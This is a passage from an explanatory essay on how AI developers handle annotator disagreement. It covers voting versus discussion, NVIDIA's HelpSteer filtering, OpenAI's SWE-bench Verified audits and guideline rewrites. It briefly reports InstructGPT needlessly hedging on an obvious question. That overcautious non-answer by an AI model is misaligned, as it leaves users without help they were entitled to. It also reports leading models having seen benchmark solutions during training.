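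In Chen and colleagues' early trials, workers received little training, and many discussions were ineffective because one or both workers didn't understand the instructions. The researchers then required workers to pass tests during training and taught them what a good argument looks like. They also noticed that workers persuaded their partners more easily when they referred to the guidelines. For the first task, they therefore rewrote the guidelines as five short, named rules, so that a worker who was right could cite a rule instead of relying on confidence.

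Live discussion is also expensive because both workers must be online at the same time, and some have to wait for a partner. This may help explain why a vendor under pressure to deliver would hold quick meetings with little preparation, though the Cicero experiments give no reason to expect good results from such meetings.

### Voting and discussion in the diagnosis of eye disease

Google researchers Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) directly compared voting with discussion in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. They studied photographs of the retina from people screened for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause vision loss. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the most advanced stage. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed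 on until all three agreed, partly in live sessions.

The table, calculated from the study's results, compares the specialists' majority grade before discussion with their final consensus.

| Majority grade before discussion | Photographs | Grade lowered | Grade unchanged | Grade raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,549 | – | 1,469 | 80 |
| Mild | 69 | 4 | 62 | 3 |
| Moderate | 141 | 10 | 118 | 13 |
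| Severe | 38 | 1 | 36 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 1 | 15 | – |
| Total | 1,813 | 16 | 1,700 | 97 |

Discussion changed only 6% of the grades, but it raised about six times as many as it lowered. This makes sense because early signs of the disease are easy to miss. They include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that look like small dots. If only one specialist notices a dot, a majority vote discards the finding, as it did with a lone radiologist's finding in Walter and Irwig's X-ray study. In a discussion, that specialist can show it to the others.

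The changes mattered most for patients with more serious disease. After discussion, the panel found moderate or worse retinopathy in 210 photographs. The majority vote had missed 25 of them, or 11.9%. Individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%, so voting was better than relying on one person.

These figures probably make discussion look somewhat better than it is. Krause and colleagues used the panel's own consensus as the correct answer, so the consensus was right by definition. The specialists also discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so if all three overlooked the same dot, the error stayed in the data.

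*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), a later Google study, tested whether other specialists would reach the same conclusions. Five panels of three specialists graded the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, and the other four worked remotely, reviewing each disputed photograph in turn until they agreed. Their grades closely matched the in-person panel's, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. (These kappas give partial credit for near misses, so they aren't comparable with those for preference pairs.) If the results had depended mainly on which specialist was most forceful, the panels would probably have differed more. The specialists could still make the same mistakes, since they belong to the same profession.

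Two of the remote panels graded specific features of each photograph with a structured rubric. They settled their disagreements in fewer rounds than the two panels that gave only an overall grade. Like the named rules in Cicero, the rubric probably helped specialists find exactly where they differed.

Krause and colleagues also learned from the discussions that some specialists had departed from the study's protocol. When checking for macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina, they had counted fatty deposits within a wider area than the protocol specified. The specialists then reassessed every photograph that might show the condition. A majority vote would have settled each photograph without revealing this difference. The specialists also found that the official definitions were ambiguous at the boundaries between grades, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on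 more precise ones. Some of the improvement therefore came from better instructions, which a company could also give to annotators who never meet.

The consensus grades were also useful for developing AI. Discussing all 1.6 million training images would have been far too expensive, so Google had specialists discuss a separate set of 3,737 images, equal to about 0.22% of the training set, and used these to choose the model's settings. It also tested models against the consensus grades. When the researchers increased image resolution, the model's ability to detect mild or worse disease seemed to improve by only about 1% when judged against majority grades. Measuring against consensus grades revealed more of the improvement, with the model's score on a standard measure rising from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect.

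A lab could likewise reserve discussion for the small set of items it uses to test its models. The study doesn't show how training on discussed labels would affect a model, since Google didn't train on them. The final model was also better partly because the researchers had enlarged the training set and changed the network.

### Disagreements that discussion can't settle

Annotators who compare chatbot responses can sometimes show each other evidence as concrete as a microaneurysm, such as a broken link or code that doesn't run. But most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined didn't involve errors, so annotators usually have no such evidence. In the rice example, both annotators can see the paragraph about food poisoning, and no evidence will settle whether the user is better off with it.

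In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues studied discussion among crowdworkers on one objective and one subjective task. Whether workers could settle a case depended on how much and why they initially disagreed, and on the amount and quality of their discussion.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, offer a useful way to sort these reasons. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. An "error" means that an annotator didn't follow the instructions, which a colleague can often point out. "Ambiguity" means that the instructions don't settle the question. Two annotators can agree on an interpretation, but the next pair may agree on a different one unless the company changes the guidelines. "Impossibility" means that the item lacks the necessary information,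 which discussion can't supply. "Subjectivity" means that the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs. "Identity" means that the label came from the wrong kind of annotator, for example an AI in a study of human preferences.

Discussion can still help with some questions that seem to be about values. Munir and colleagues describe research on hate speech in conflict zones in which annotators disagreed on up to 71% of cases. In their view, only discussion among local experts could resolve such differences, because the experts could explain context that a single label doesn't capture. An annotator may change their answer for a good reason after learning that a harmless-looking phrase is a local slur, but that fact gives no reason to change to someone who already knew it and thinks a chatbot should be allowed to quote the phrase.

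It makes sense to let annotators finish a discussion without agreeing, as Cicero did. If a company requires consensus on every item, annotators must settle even disputes that neither side can win by argument, and the more persistent or senior annotator may decide the label.

### What is lost when only the final answer is stored

If the final label for the rice question favors the longer response, all the annotators may have preferred it, a reviewer may have overruled them, or one rater may have kept arguing until another gave in. If the company stores only the final label, nobody can later tell which happened. The people who made the label may also have known it was doubtful. Several researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues believed some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for the next stage of their work.

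Krause and colleagues kept each specialist's original grade. Without those grades, they could not have counted the 25 serious cases that the vote missed. Commercial software doesn't always encourage labs to keep the original labels. Unlike Scale AI's consensus pipeline, Encord exports only the labels that reviewers mark as best, so a lab that wants the others has to get them another way. Munir and colleagues found that datasets rarely come with a record of the small decisions workers made, such as how to treat a borderline case.

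A company that keeps everyone's first answer, the final answer and the reasons for any change can check whether its meetings work. If one rater wins 45 out of 50 arguments against a range of colleagues, that person may be unusually good or forceful. Gold items would help tell which, since a good rater should win mostly when they are right. The company could also ask raters to judge the same items again in private a few weeks later. Raters who were persuaded should keep the new answer, while those who gave in under pressure will often return to their first one.

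A company needs the same records to judge its reviewers. The labels from before the review show how many wrong labels a reviewer corrects and how many right ones they make wrong. Without those earlier labels, the company can't tell whether paying for review has made its data better or worse.

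## Dropping contested items and outlying answers

A company can also remove a disagreement from the data without settling it, either by dropping the whole item or by deleting the answers furthest from the rest. The remaining labels are more consistent and usually easier to train on, but the model is not trained on some of the annotators' judgments. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best documented example, because the company has published its rules and much of their effect on the data.

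### The rules for HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2's annotators scored two responses to each prompt, one after the other, from 0 to 4. They gave separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but helpfulness decided which samples stayed. Wang and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

1. Three annotators score each response.
2. If their helpfulness scores differ by more than 2 points, two more annotators score it.
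3. NVIDIA keeps the three annotations that agree most and deletes the others.
4. The vendor, Scale AI, runs automated checks and has people review each annotation at least twice. It also removes the work of annotators it considers "untrusted" or who consistently disagree with others.
5. If the remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differ by more than 2 points, NVIDIA drops the pair.

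The final score is the average of the annotations that remain. Suppose the first three annotators give a response 0, 1 and 4 for helpfulness. If the two extra annotators give 3 and 4, NVIDIA keeps 3, 4 and 4, and the response scores about 3.7. If they both give 0, NVIDIA keeps the three zeros, and the response scores 0. The two extra annotators can therefore determine whether a contested response scores near the top of the scale or at the bottom, and the final score doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

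Each sample had 3.41 annotators on average, so about one in five samples needed two extra annotators. The last step removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations. Keeping three annotations per sample and then dropping a tenth of the samples would remove only about 21% of the annotations, so most of the other exclusions probably came from Scale AI's checks, which Wang and colleagues describe only briefly.

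The table shows how agreement changed. The kappas weight each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores, so a 4-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a 1-point one.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotations | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines, checks and keeping the closest three | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
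| After dropping samples that still disagreed | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Most of the improvement in agreement on helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706, came before NVIDIA dropped any samples for disagreement. During that period, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear. That may have led annotators to agree more. But Scale AI was also removing annotators who often disagreed with others, and NVIDIA was deleting outlying annotations, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the clearer guidelines.

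The final rise in agreement on helpfulness, from 0.706 to 0.791, came from NVIDIA dropping the samples whose helpfulness scores differed most, not from annotators getting better at the task. Agreement on correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness, rose by 0.078, while agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01.

### Five scores that become three

NVIDIA later applied similar rules to direct comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes preference labels for the same response pairs, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, because NVIDIA wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of staying neutral. They could decline to choose only by marking both responses as invalid.

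HelpSteer3-Preference, the larger dataset from 2025, uses the same scale with three to five annotators per pair. Wang and colleagues processed it as follows:

- They dropped a pair if even one annotator marked both responses as invalid.
- They kept the three scores closest to one another.
- They dropped the pair if those three scores differed by more than 2.
- They averaged the three scores and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.
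- They left pairs with a final score of 0 out of reward-model training, though these pairs are still in the public dataset.

Suppose five annotators give a pair −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2. The three closest scores, +1, +2 and +2, average 1.67, which rounds to a label of +2, meaning that the second response is better. Two of the five annotators preferred the first response, but the label does not reflect their scores. If all five scores had been averaged, the result would have been 0.4, which rounds to 0, and NVIDIA would not have used the pair to train a reward model.

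The result also depends heavily on how many people label the pair:

| Scores | Closest three | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2, +2, +2 | −2, +2, +2 | Dropped, because the scores differ by 4 |
| −2, −2, +2, +2 | Two on one side and one on the other | Dropped, because the scores differ by 4 |
| −2, −2, +2, +2, +2 | +2, +2, +2 | Kept with the label +2 |
| −3, −3, +2, +3, +3 | +2, +3, +3 | Kept with the label +3 |
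| −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | Labeled 0 and left out of training |

With five annotators, the limit of 2 points can never remove a pair. At least three of the five must prefer the same response, and any three scores on the same side of the scale are within 2 points of one another. The limit is meant to remove pairs that are too subjective, or on which annotators missed something important, but it can do so only when a pair has fewer than five scores. On HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, the closest three of five scores also can't differ by more than 2. The samples that NVIDIA dropped from HelpSteer2 must therefore have had fewer than five usable scores, unless NVIDIA chose the closest three by looking at several attributes together.

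By contrast, a single annotator who marks both responses as invalid can remove a pair from HelpSteer3-Preference, no matter how many others disagree. This makes sense for obvious errors. In one example from NVIDIA's guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and both responses are wrong. If only one annotator checks the answer, the others' preferences are of little use.

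### Why agreement after filtering proves little

If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will choose the same one. A company that keeps only the three closest answers will then find perfect agreement on every item, and a kappa of 1.

Keeping only the closest scores would also produce high agreement from random answers on NVIDIA's scale. If five people picked at random from the six options, the closest three scores would have a weighted kappa between about 0.82 and 0.89, depending on whether the step from −1 to +1 counts as one point or two. NVIDIA reports a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference.

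NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not guessing. The best evidence comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, for which Wang and colleagues measured agreement before and after filtering:

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All scores | 0.489 |
| Closest three, without pairs that differ by more than 2 | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs labeled 0 | 0.878 |

All three figures describe the same annotators' work under the same guidelines. The first shows moderate agreement, which random scores would not produce. With three annotators per pair, random scores would also fail the filter about 72% of the time, whereas NVIDIA dropped only about 10% of its pairs. A reader can therefore judge how far annotators agreed from the kappa before filtering and the amount of data removed. NVIDIA gives both for HelpSteer2-Preference, but for HelpSteer3-Preference it reports agreement only after filtering.

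Some of the high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference may still be real, since NVIDIA recruited specialists for science, coding and languages. The kappa of 0.890 doesn't measure how much they contributed, because filtering alone could raise agreement to about that level.

### Pairs that come out nearly equal

In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the pairs that passed the first filter had a final score of 0. When three scores are kept, a pair can score 0 only if all three annotators expressed a slight preference but disagreed on which response was better. NVIDIA's guidelines reserve slight preferences for differences that are minor or "a matter of personal preference". The rule against training on zeros therefore removes many pairs on which annotators simply differed in taste.

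NVIDIA's motive was reasonable, since a score near zero is weak evidence of which response is better. Wang and colleagues also expect annotators to make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. The two filters left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original number.

The strength of a preference also matters in training. NVIDIA's best reward models use the penalty

L = −m × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

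which is the usual reward-model penalty multiplied by m, the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. A pair labeled 0 would have no effect even if it stayed in the dataset, since m would be 0. The pair in the table with scores of −3, −3, +2, +3 and +3 would get the maximum weight of 3, although two annotators thought that the other response was much better. Three annotators with mild differences in taste can thus remove a pair from training, while five annotators with violent ones can produce one of its strongest labels.

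A lab could instead keep near-equal pairs and count each pair as half a vote for each response. The reward model's penalty would then be lowest when it scored the two responses equally. The model would train on both pairs with a winner and pairs that people like about equally.

Whether a pair counts as a tie also depends on what the company asked annotators. When Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2's original scores to train a chatbot with direct preference optimization, they discarded pairs in which both responses had the same helpfulness score, leaving 7,221 of about 10,100 training pairs. But when annotators compared the responses directly, they consistently preferred one in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so dropping those pairs as ties would lose preferences that annotators shared.

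Excluding pairs with a score of zero from training probably removes a larger share of the multilingual pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference than of the others. Multilingual scores cluster near zero, possibly because a different vendor's annotators gave milder verdicts.

### What dropping gains

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three versions of the HelpSteer2-Preference data to test the effect of filtering. They measured how often each model chose the better response on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs with known answers.

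| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest three scores, large disagreements dropped | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Closest three scores, large disagreements kept | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| All scores, large disagreements kept | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

Filtering reduced the overall error rate from 7.7% to 6.3%. The largest gain, 3.5 points, was on hard chat prompts, where the reward model has to tell an excellent response from a good one. The filtered model improved even though it had less data to learn from, so the deleted labels seem to have done more harm than good, at least by this measure.

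The difference is small, however, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. They also chose the version of each model that did best on RewardBench itself, which makes differences of a point or less harder to interpret. They didn't separately test the effect of leaving out pairs labeled 0.

RewardBench also favors filtering because every pair in it has one right answer, so a reward model gets no credit for recognizing that people would be divided. NVIDIA's researchers have since stopped using the benchmark for other reasons. By 2025, the best models were scoring above 95%, and some of the correct answers could be identified by their formatting.

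Results across datasets also favor careful labeling over volume. The same Llama 3 base model scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs and 73.9 after training on Anthropic's early preference data, which contains more than 160,000 comparisons. It scored 66.1 after training on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response. But these datasets also differ in their prompts, response quality and annotation tasks, so filtering explains only part of the gap.

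Some developers change suspicious labels instead of dropping them. The filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps a pair if two reward models agree with its label and reverses the label if both disagree. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with 69% and 57% for a filter based on one older reward model. Reversing a mistaken label saves a useful pair, but if the label expressed an unusual, sincere preference, the dataset will record the opposite of what that person wanted.

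### What dropping loses

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA knew they might be deleting sincere opinions. They write in the HelpSteer2 paper that annotators may differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" as well as misunderstandings. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise.

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on HelpSteer2, restored the annotations that NVIDIA had left out and worked out which response each annotator preferred. The weighted kappa for those preferences was only 0.389. The researchers attribute most disagreement to taste or unclear prompts. If they are right, dropping pairs because annotators disagree removes some mistakes but mostly differences of opinion.

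Dropping contested pairs can also favor the majority more than a vote would. Suppose 60% of annotators strongly prefer blunt feedback on poems and 40% strongly prefer gentle feedback, so every score is −2 or +2. With three annotators per pair, NVIDIA's filter would keep only unanimous pairs. All three annotators would prefer blunt feedback on 21.6% of pairs and gentle feedback on 6.4%. The filter would drop the other 72%, and 77% of the remaining pairs would favor blunt feedback. A three-person majority vote would keep every pair and favor blunt feedback on 64.8%.

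The reward model still has to score responses like the ones the company dropped, but after training on easier cases. Zhang and colleagues tested an NVIDIA reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels. On MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 7.33 points. On pairs that most annotators considered a tie, the average difference was still 3.48 points. Dropping ties from training may be one reason, since it gave the model few chances to learn that two different responses can be equally good.

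Filtering does less damage if a company first identifies the kind of disagreement it has. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed on it. The paper says it filtered out only logical contradictions, which it treats as errors, and kept differences in judgment that left the basic preference intact. This approach allows annotators to disagree about how much better a response is, but it doesn't help much when two annotators have good reasons to prefer different responses.

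*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes earlier research that treats low agreement as a sign that an item is hard and moves such items to a separate training or test set. The company can then leave them out of a particular training run without discarding them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) accepts filtering mainly where the problems come from identifiable annotators or items, and warns that filtering may remove valid data as well as noise. It lists giving doubtful labels less weight as one alternative.

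Dropping contested items is often sensible for factual questions and badly written prompts, especially when a correct answer would be expensive to find. It is much harder to defend for questions such as when a chatbot should refuse a request, because annotators are unlikely to agree on these questions and a lab most needs to know what people think about them.

### When one objection is enough to remove a test question

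Contested items cause a different problem in tests of AI models, where a model can lose points for a good response if the question is unclear or its official answer is wrong. Test designers therefore have good reason to drop doubtful questions, even if they lose some sound ones too.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an unusually strict filter for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its solution. Some tests were unfair. One required a warning message with exact wording that the description never mentioned, so even a correct fix would almost certainly fail.

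OpenAI recruited 93 software developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its engineers had labeled. Three developers then separately reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: a description that was too vague, and hidden tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed a task if that rating was 2 or 3 for either fault, so one developer could remove a task that the other two considered fine. It also removed tasks with other major problems.

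Suppose each of three developers notices a real fault 60% of the time and objects to a sound task 20% of the time, independently of the others. Dropping every task that draws at least one objection would remove 94% of the faulty tasks, but also 49% of the sound ones. Dropping only those that a majority objects to would remove 65% of the faulty tasks and 10% of the sound ones. For a test, the first rule may be worth the loss of more sound tasks, provided that enough tasks remain.

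OpenAI's filter removed 68.3% of the tasks, which the company said was probably "overzealous", and it built the final test, SWE-bench Verified, from 500 of the remaining tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new test, up from 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter had removed many impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

But the filter also removed most of the hard tasks. About 22% of the original tasks, or roughly 377 of the 1,699, would have taken an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI tried to include as many of these as it could, and ended up with 45. About 12% of the longer tasks passed the filter, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Longer tasks may have more faults, or they may give reviewers more to object to. Either way, the new test contained relatively few of the tasks that would later have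 been most useful for telling strong models apart.

The strict filter also missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they reported. This review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82 of the 500 in the full test. All the faulty tasks had passed the original review without a severe rating. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description didn't give.

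Acting on any reviewer's objection doesn't help when all three reviewers miss the same fault, which is more likely if they have not seen how capable models fail. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and solutions during training. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too, after an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software first picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Five engineers then judged each suspicious task independently before looking at the software's analysis, and sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. They identified 249 broken tasks, while a separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified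 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken. It now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models, instead of taking them from old software projects.

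## Rewriting the instructions

When a company drops an item its annotators disagree about, they will probably disagree again about the next item of the same kind. If a gap in the guidelines causes the disagreement, the company may do better to write a rule for such cases, which annotators then apply. This is often the remedy that takes the least work, because one new sentence can settle thousands of items. The person who writes the rule also has more influence over the model than any single annotator.

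### From a question to a rule

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are vegetarian and, three messages later, asks what to cook tonight. The chatbot replies with a clear, well-organized recipe for roast chicken. Two annotators score the reply for coherence from 0 to 4. One gives it a 4 because the recipe makes sense from start to finish, and the other gives it a 1 because the chatbot ignored what the user wrote earlier.

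Both annotators read carefully, so extra votes would only show which reading is more popular. A company that wants one reading can go through four steps:

1. An annotator asks how to treat such cases, or the company notices the conflicting scores.
2. Someone in charge of the project makes a ruling, for example that coherence covers the whole conversation.
3. The company adds the ruling to the guidelines, ideally with the chicken recipe as an example.
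4. Annotators follow the rule on later items, and the company decides whether to relabel the earlier ones.

While building HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA worked with Scale AI to clarify whether coherence scores should take earlier turns into account, since about 29% of the samples were conversations with several turns. They also clarified how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. Agreement rose afterward, partly because of filtering. Under OpenAI's instructions for judging InstructGPT, asking the user for clarification counted as helpful if the request was too confusing.

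A company's ruling doesn't have to match what most annotators think. If three out of four would have given the chicken recipe a 4, the company can still rule that it deserves a low score, and annotators who follow the rule will agree almost perfectly. High agreement after a revision shows that annotators understood the rule, but they might not have chosen it.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team of annotators small, partly to make close communication easier. They changed the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure, and revised parts that were confusing or inconsistent.

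OpenAI originally asked annotators to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. It replaced the question with narrower ones that annotators can answer mostly from the text itself, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

Even detailed rules left a lot to judgment. In the final evaluations, annotators usually had to favor the more truthful and harmless output. They could favor the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task wasn't in a high-stakes field such as medical or legal advice. Two annotators could apply this rule and still disagree about what counts as "much" or "slightly". For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to ask themselves which output they would rather receive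 from a customer assistant.

OpenAI's researchers told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was obvious. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers also acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions.

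Companies can struggle to keep answering workers' questions as a project grows. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by someone who took up AI training, describes a Zoom room where five people spent all day advising confused workers. Some Mercor workers had less help. In *You Could Be Next* (2026), Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, one worker describes asking for guidance in the project's Slack channel and getting a picture of a corgi with the words "Use your judgment". The worker pointed out that a wrong judgment could get them fired. On another Mercor project, thousands of people who tagged Instagram videos for Meta moved to a new Slack workspace without team leads or help channels.

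If annotators can't ask questions, the company may not learn that its guidelines have a gap. Each annotator will fill it privately, and the company will see only the disagreement that results.

### Personal views and imposed standards

A new rule is useful only if the company wants all its annotators to apply the same standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own views, as in an opinion survey, while prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one standard set out in the guidelines. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, but a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

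The researchers tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every annotator labeled every post as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same judgment with only a short definition. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

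| Instructions | Agreement rate | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 | about 67% |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | about 71% |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | about 68% |

Annotators who gave their own views agreed about as often as OpenAI's early annotators did on preference pairs. The first group's agreement was much less impressive, because roughly 80% of its labels fell in one category and its annotators would often have matched by chance.

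The short definition made no clear difference to how much annotators agreed, and those who had it tended to split over the same posts as those who gave their own views. This suggests that people who receive only a definition fall back on their own opinions. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Roß, Rist and colleagues, 2016) had earlier reported a similar result. Two groups of internet users judged potentially hateful messages, and one group saw a definition first. Seeing it moved that group's opinions partly toward the definition but did not make their ratings more reliable. A company that defines "harmful" in one sentence should therefore not expect its annotators to apply the same standard.

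Röttger and colleagues call disagreement under prescriptive instructions "a call to action", because either an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Under descriptive instructions, disagreement may reflect a real difference in beliefs, so a low kappa doesn't mean that the data is poor.

Röttger and colleagues warn that if a company doesn't decide which kind of data it wants, its dataset will neither capture people's range of beliefs in a usable form nor apply one belief consistently. Anthropic's early project seems close to this, since crowdworkers mostly applied their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful" but a reward model combined their labels into one set of scores. The InstructGPT instructions were more prescriptive, though they also told annotators to use their "best judgment" on difficult trade-offs.

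Prescriptive guidelines also have drawbacks. The company has to choose a standard, which may overlook minority views if people who hold them don't help write it. No set of rules covers every case, and annotators' biases can persist even where a rule exists. Long guidelines also take time to learn. Chris, one of the Mercor workers in Dzieza's feature, was so worried about missing time targets that he turned off the company's tracking software while he read the instructions, so he wasn't paid for that time. Rules that work well in a study with 200 posts may work less well when annotators don't have time to read them.

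### Testing whether a new version helps

A revision can look successful even if it has changed nothing. Suppose every item splits annotators 84 to 16, so that two of them agree 73% of the time. A company gathers the items on which two annotators disagreed, rewrites its guidelines, and gives those items to two new annotators. They will agree on 73% of them, up from zero, even if the new guidelines had no effect. A fairer test would use a random sample of items and randomly assign annotators to the old or the new version, much as Röttger and colleagues did.

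Changing the task can also shift disagreement from some items to others. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 response pairs from Anthropic's public preference data in two formats. In one, the students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither, and indicated how large the difference was. The same two students judged each item in both formats, at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

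The two students agreed about as much on ratings (weighted kappa of 0.48) as on comparisons (0.43), so the study doesn't support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. But they disagreed about mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the students' scores were at least 3 points apart, as they were for about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. These two sets overlapped by only 25%, though unrelated sets would have overlapped by roughly 11% to 15%, depending on how one matches single responses to pairs.

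The students weren't even very consistent with themselves. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, a student's verdict was the same in both formats 60% of the time. Two students using the same format gave the same verdict on 54% of pairs with ratings and 59% with comparisons. The gap is somewhat larger when measured by kappa, which was 0.50 for the same student across formats and about 0.4 for two students using the same format.

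Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are "universally ambiguous", and that disagreement depends largely on the format and the choice of annotators. This may overstate the effect of the format. The students didn't repeat either format, so the study can't separate the effect of a new question from people's ordinary day-to-day inconsistency. With only two students per item, one careless score could also make an item look ambiguous.

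The researchers combined the ratings and comparisons to get four judgments per pair, but agreement on the ambiguous pairs remained slightly worse than chance, so those pairs still had no clear label.

They also had small language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, label the same items. When they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two responses, pairs of models agreed more than the students did, with kappas of at least 0.75. But the items on which the models disagreed overlapped by less than 7% with the students' ambiguous items. That figure may not hold for the far stronger models of 2026. Still, a company shouldn't assume that items on which AI graders disagree are the ones where its guidelines confuse people.

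A company that rewrites its guidelines should test them on more than the items that caused disagreement. The new wording may settle those items but make annotators disagree about others they had agreed on.

### When the rules change under the raters

Companies also change their instructions because they want something different from their raters or their models. In December 2024, Google changed the rules for people who rated its Gemini chatbot through the contractor GlobalLogic, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked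 expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

When Google told contractors not to skip tasks beyond their expertise, one objected that the purpose of skipping was to pass the task to "someone better". OpenAI had generally told its InstructGPT annotators to skip such tasks.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the rule need not make Gemini less accurate, since raters judge only what they understand. That is a fair point if raters score each quality separately, because someone who knows no astrophysics can still tell whether an explanation is well organized. It is much weaker if they have to give one overall verdict, because two raters might both prefer the tidier of two answers and miss the same error in it. Their verdicts would agree,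 so only their notes could show that an expert should look at the item, and only if someone reads them.

Some raters also had to judge accuracy in fields they didn't know. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a Guardian article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025). One worker had recently received one question on astrophysics and one on mathematics, and had to check the accuracy of both despite having "no knowledge" of either subject. Another, a writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer.

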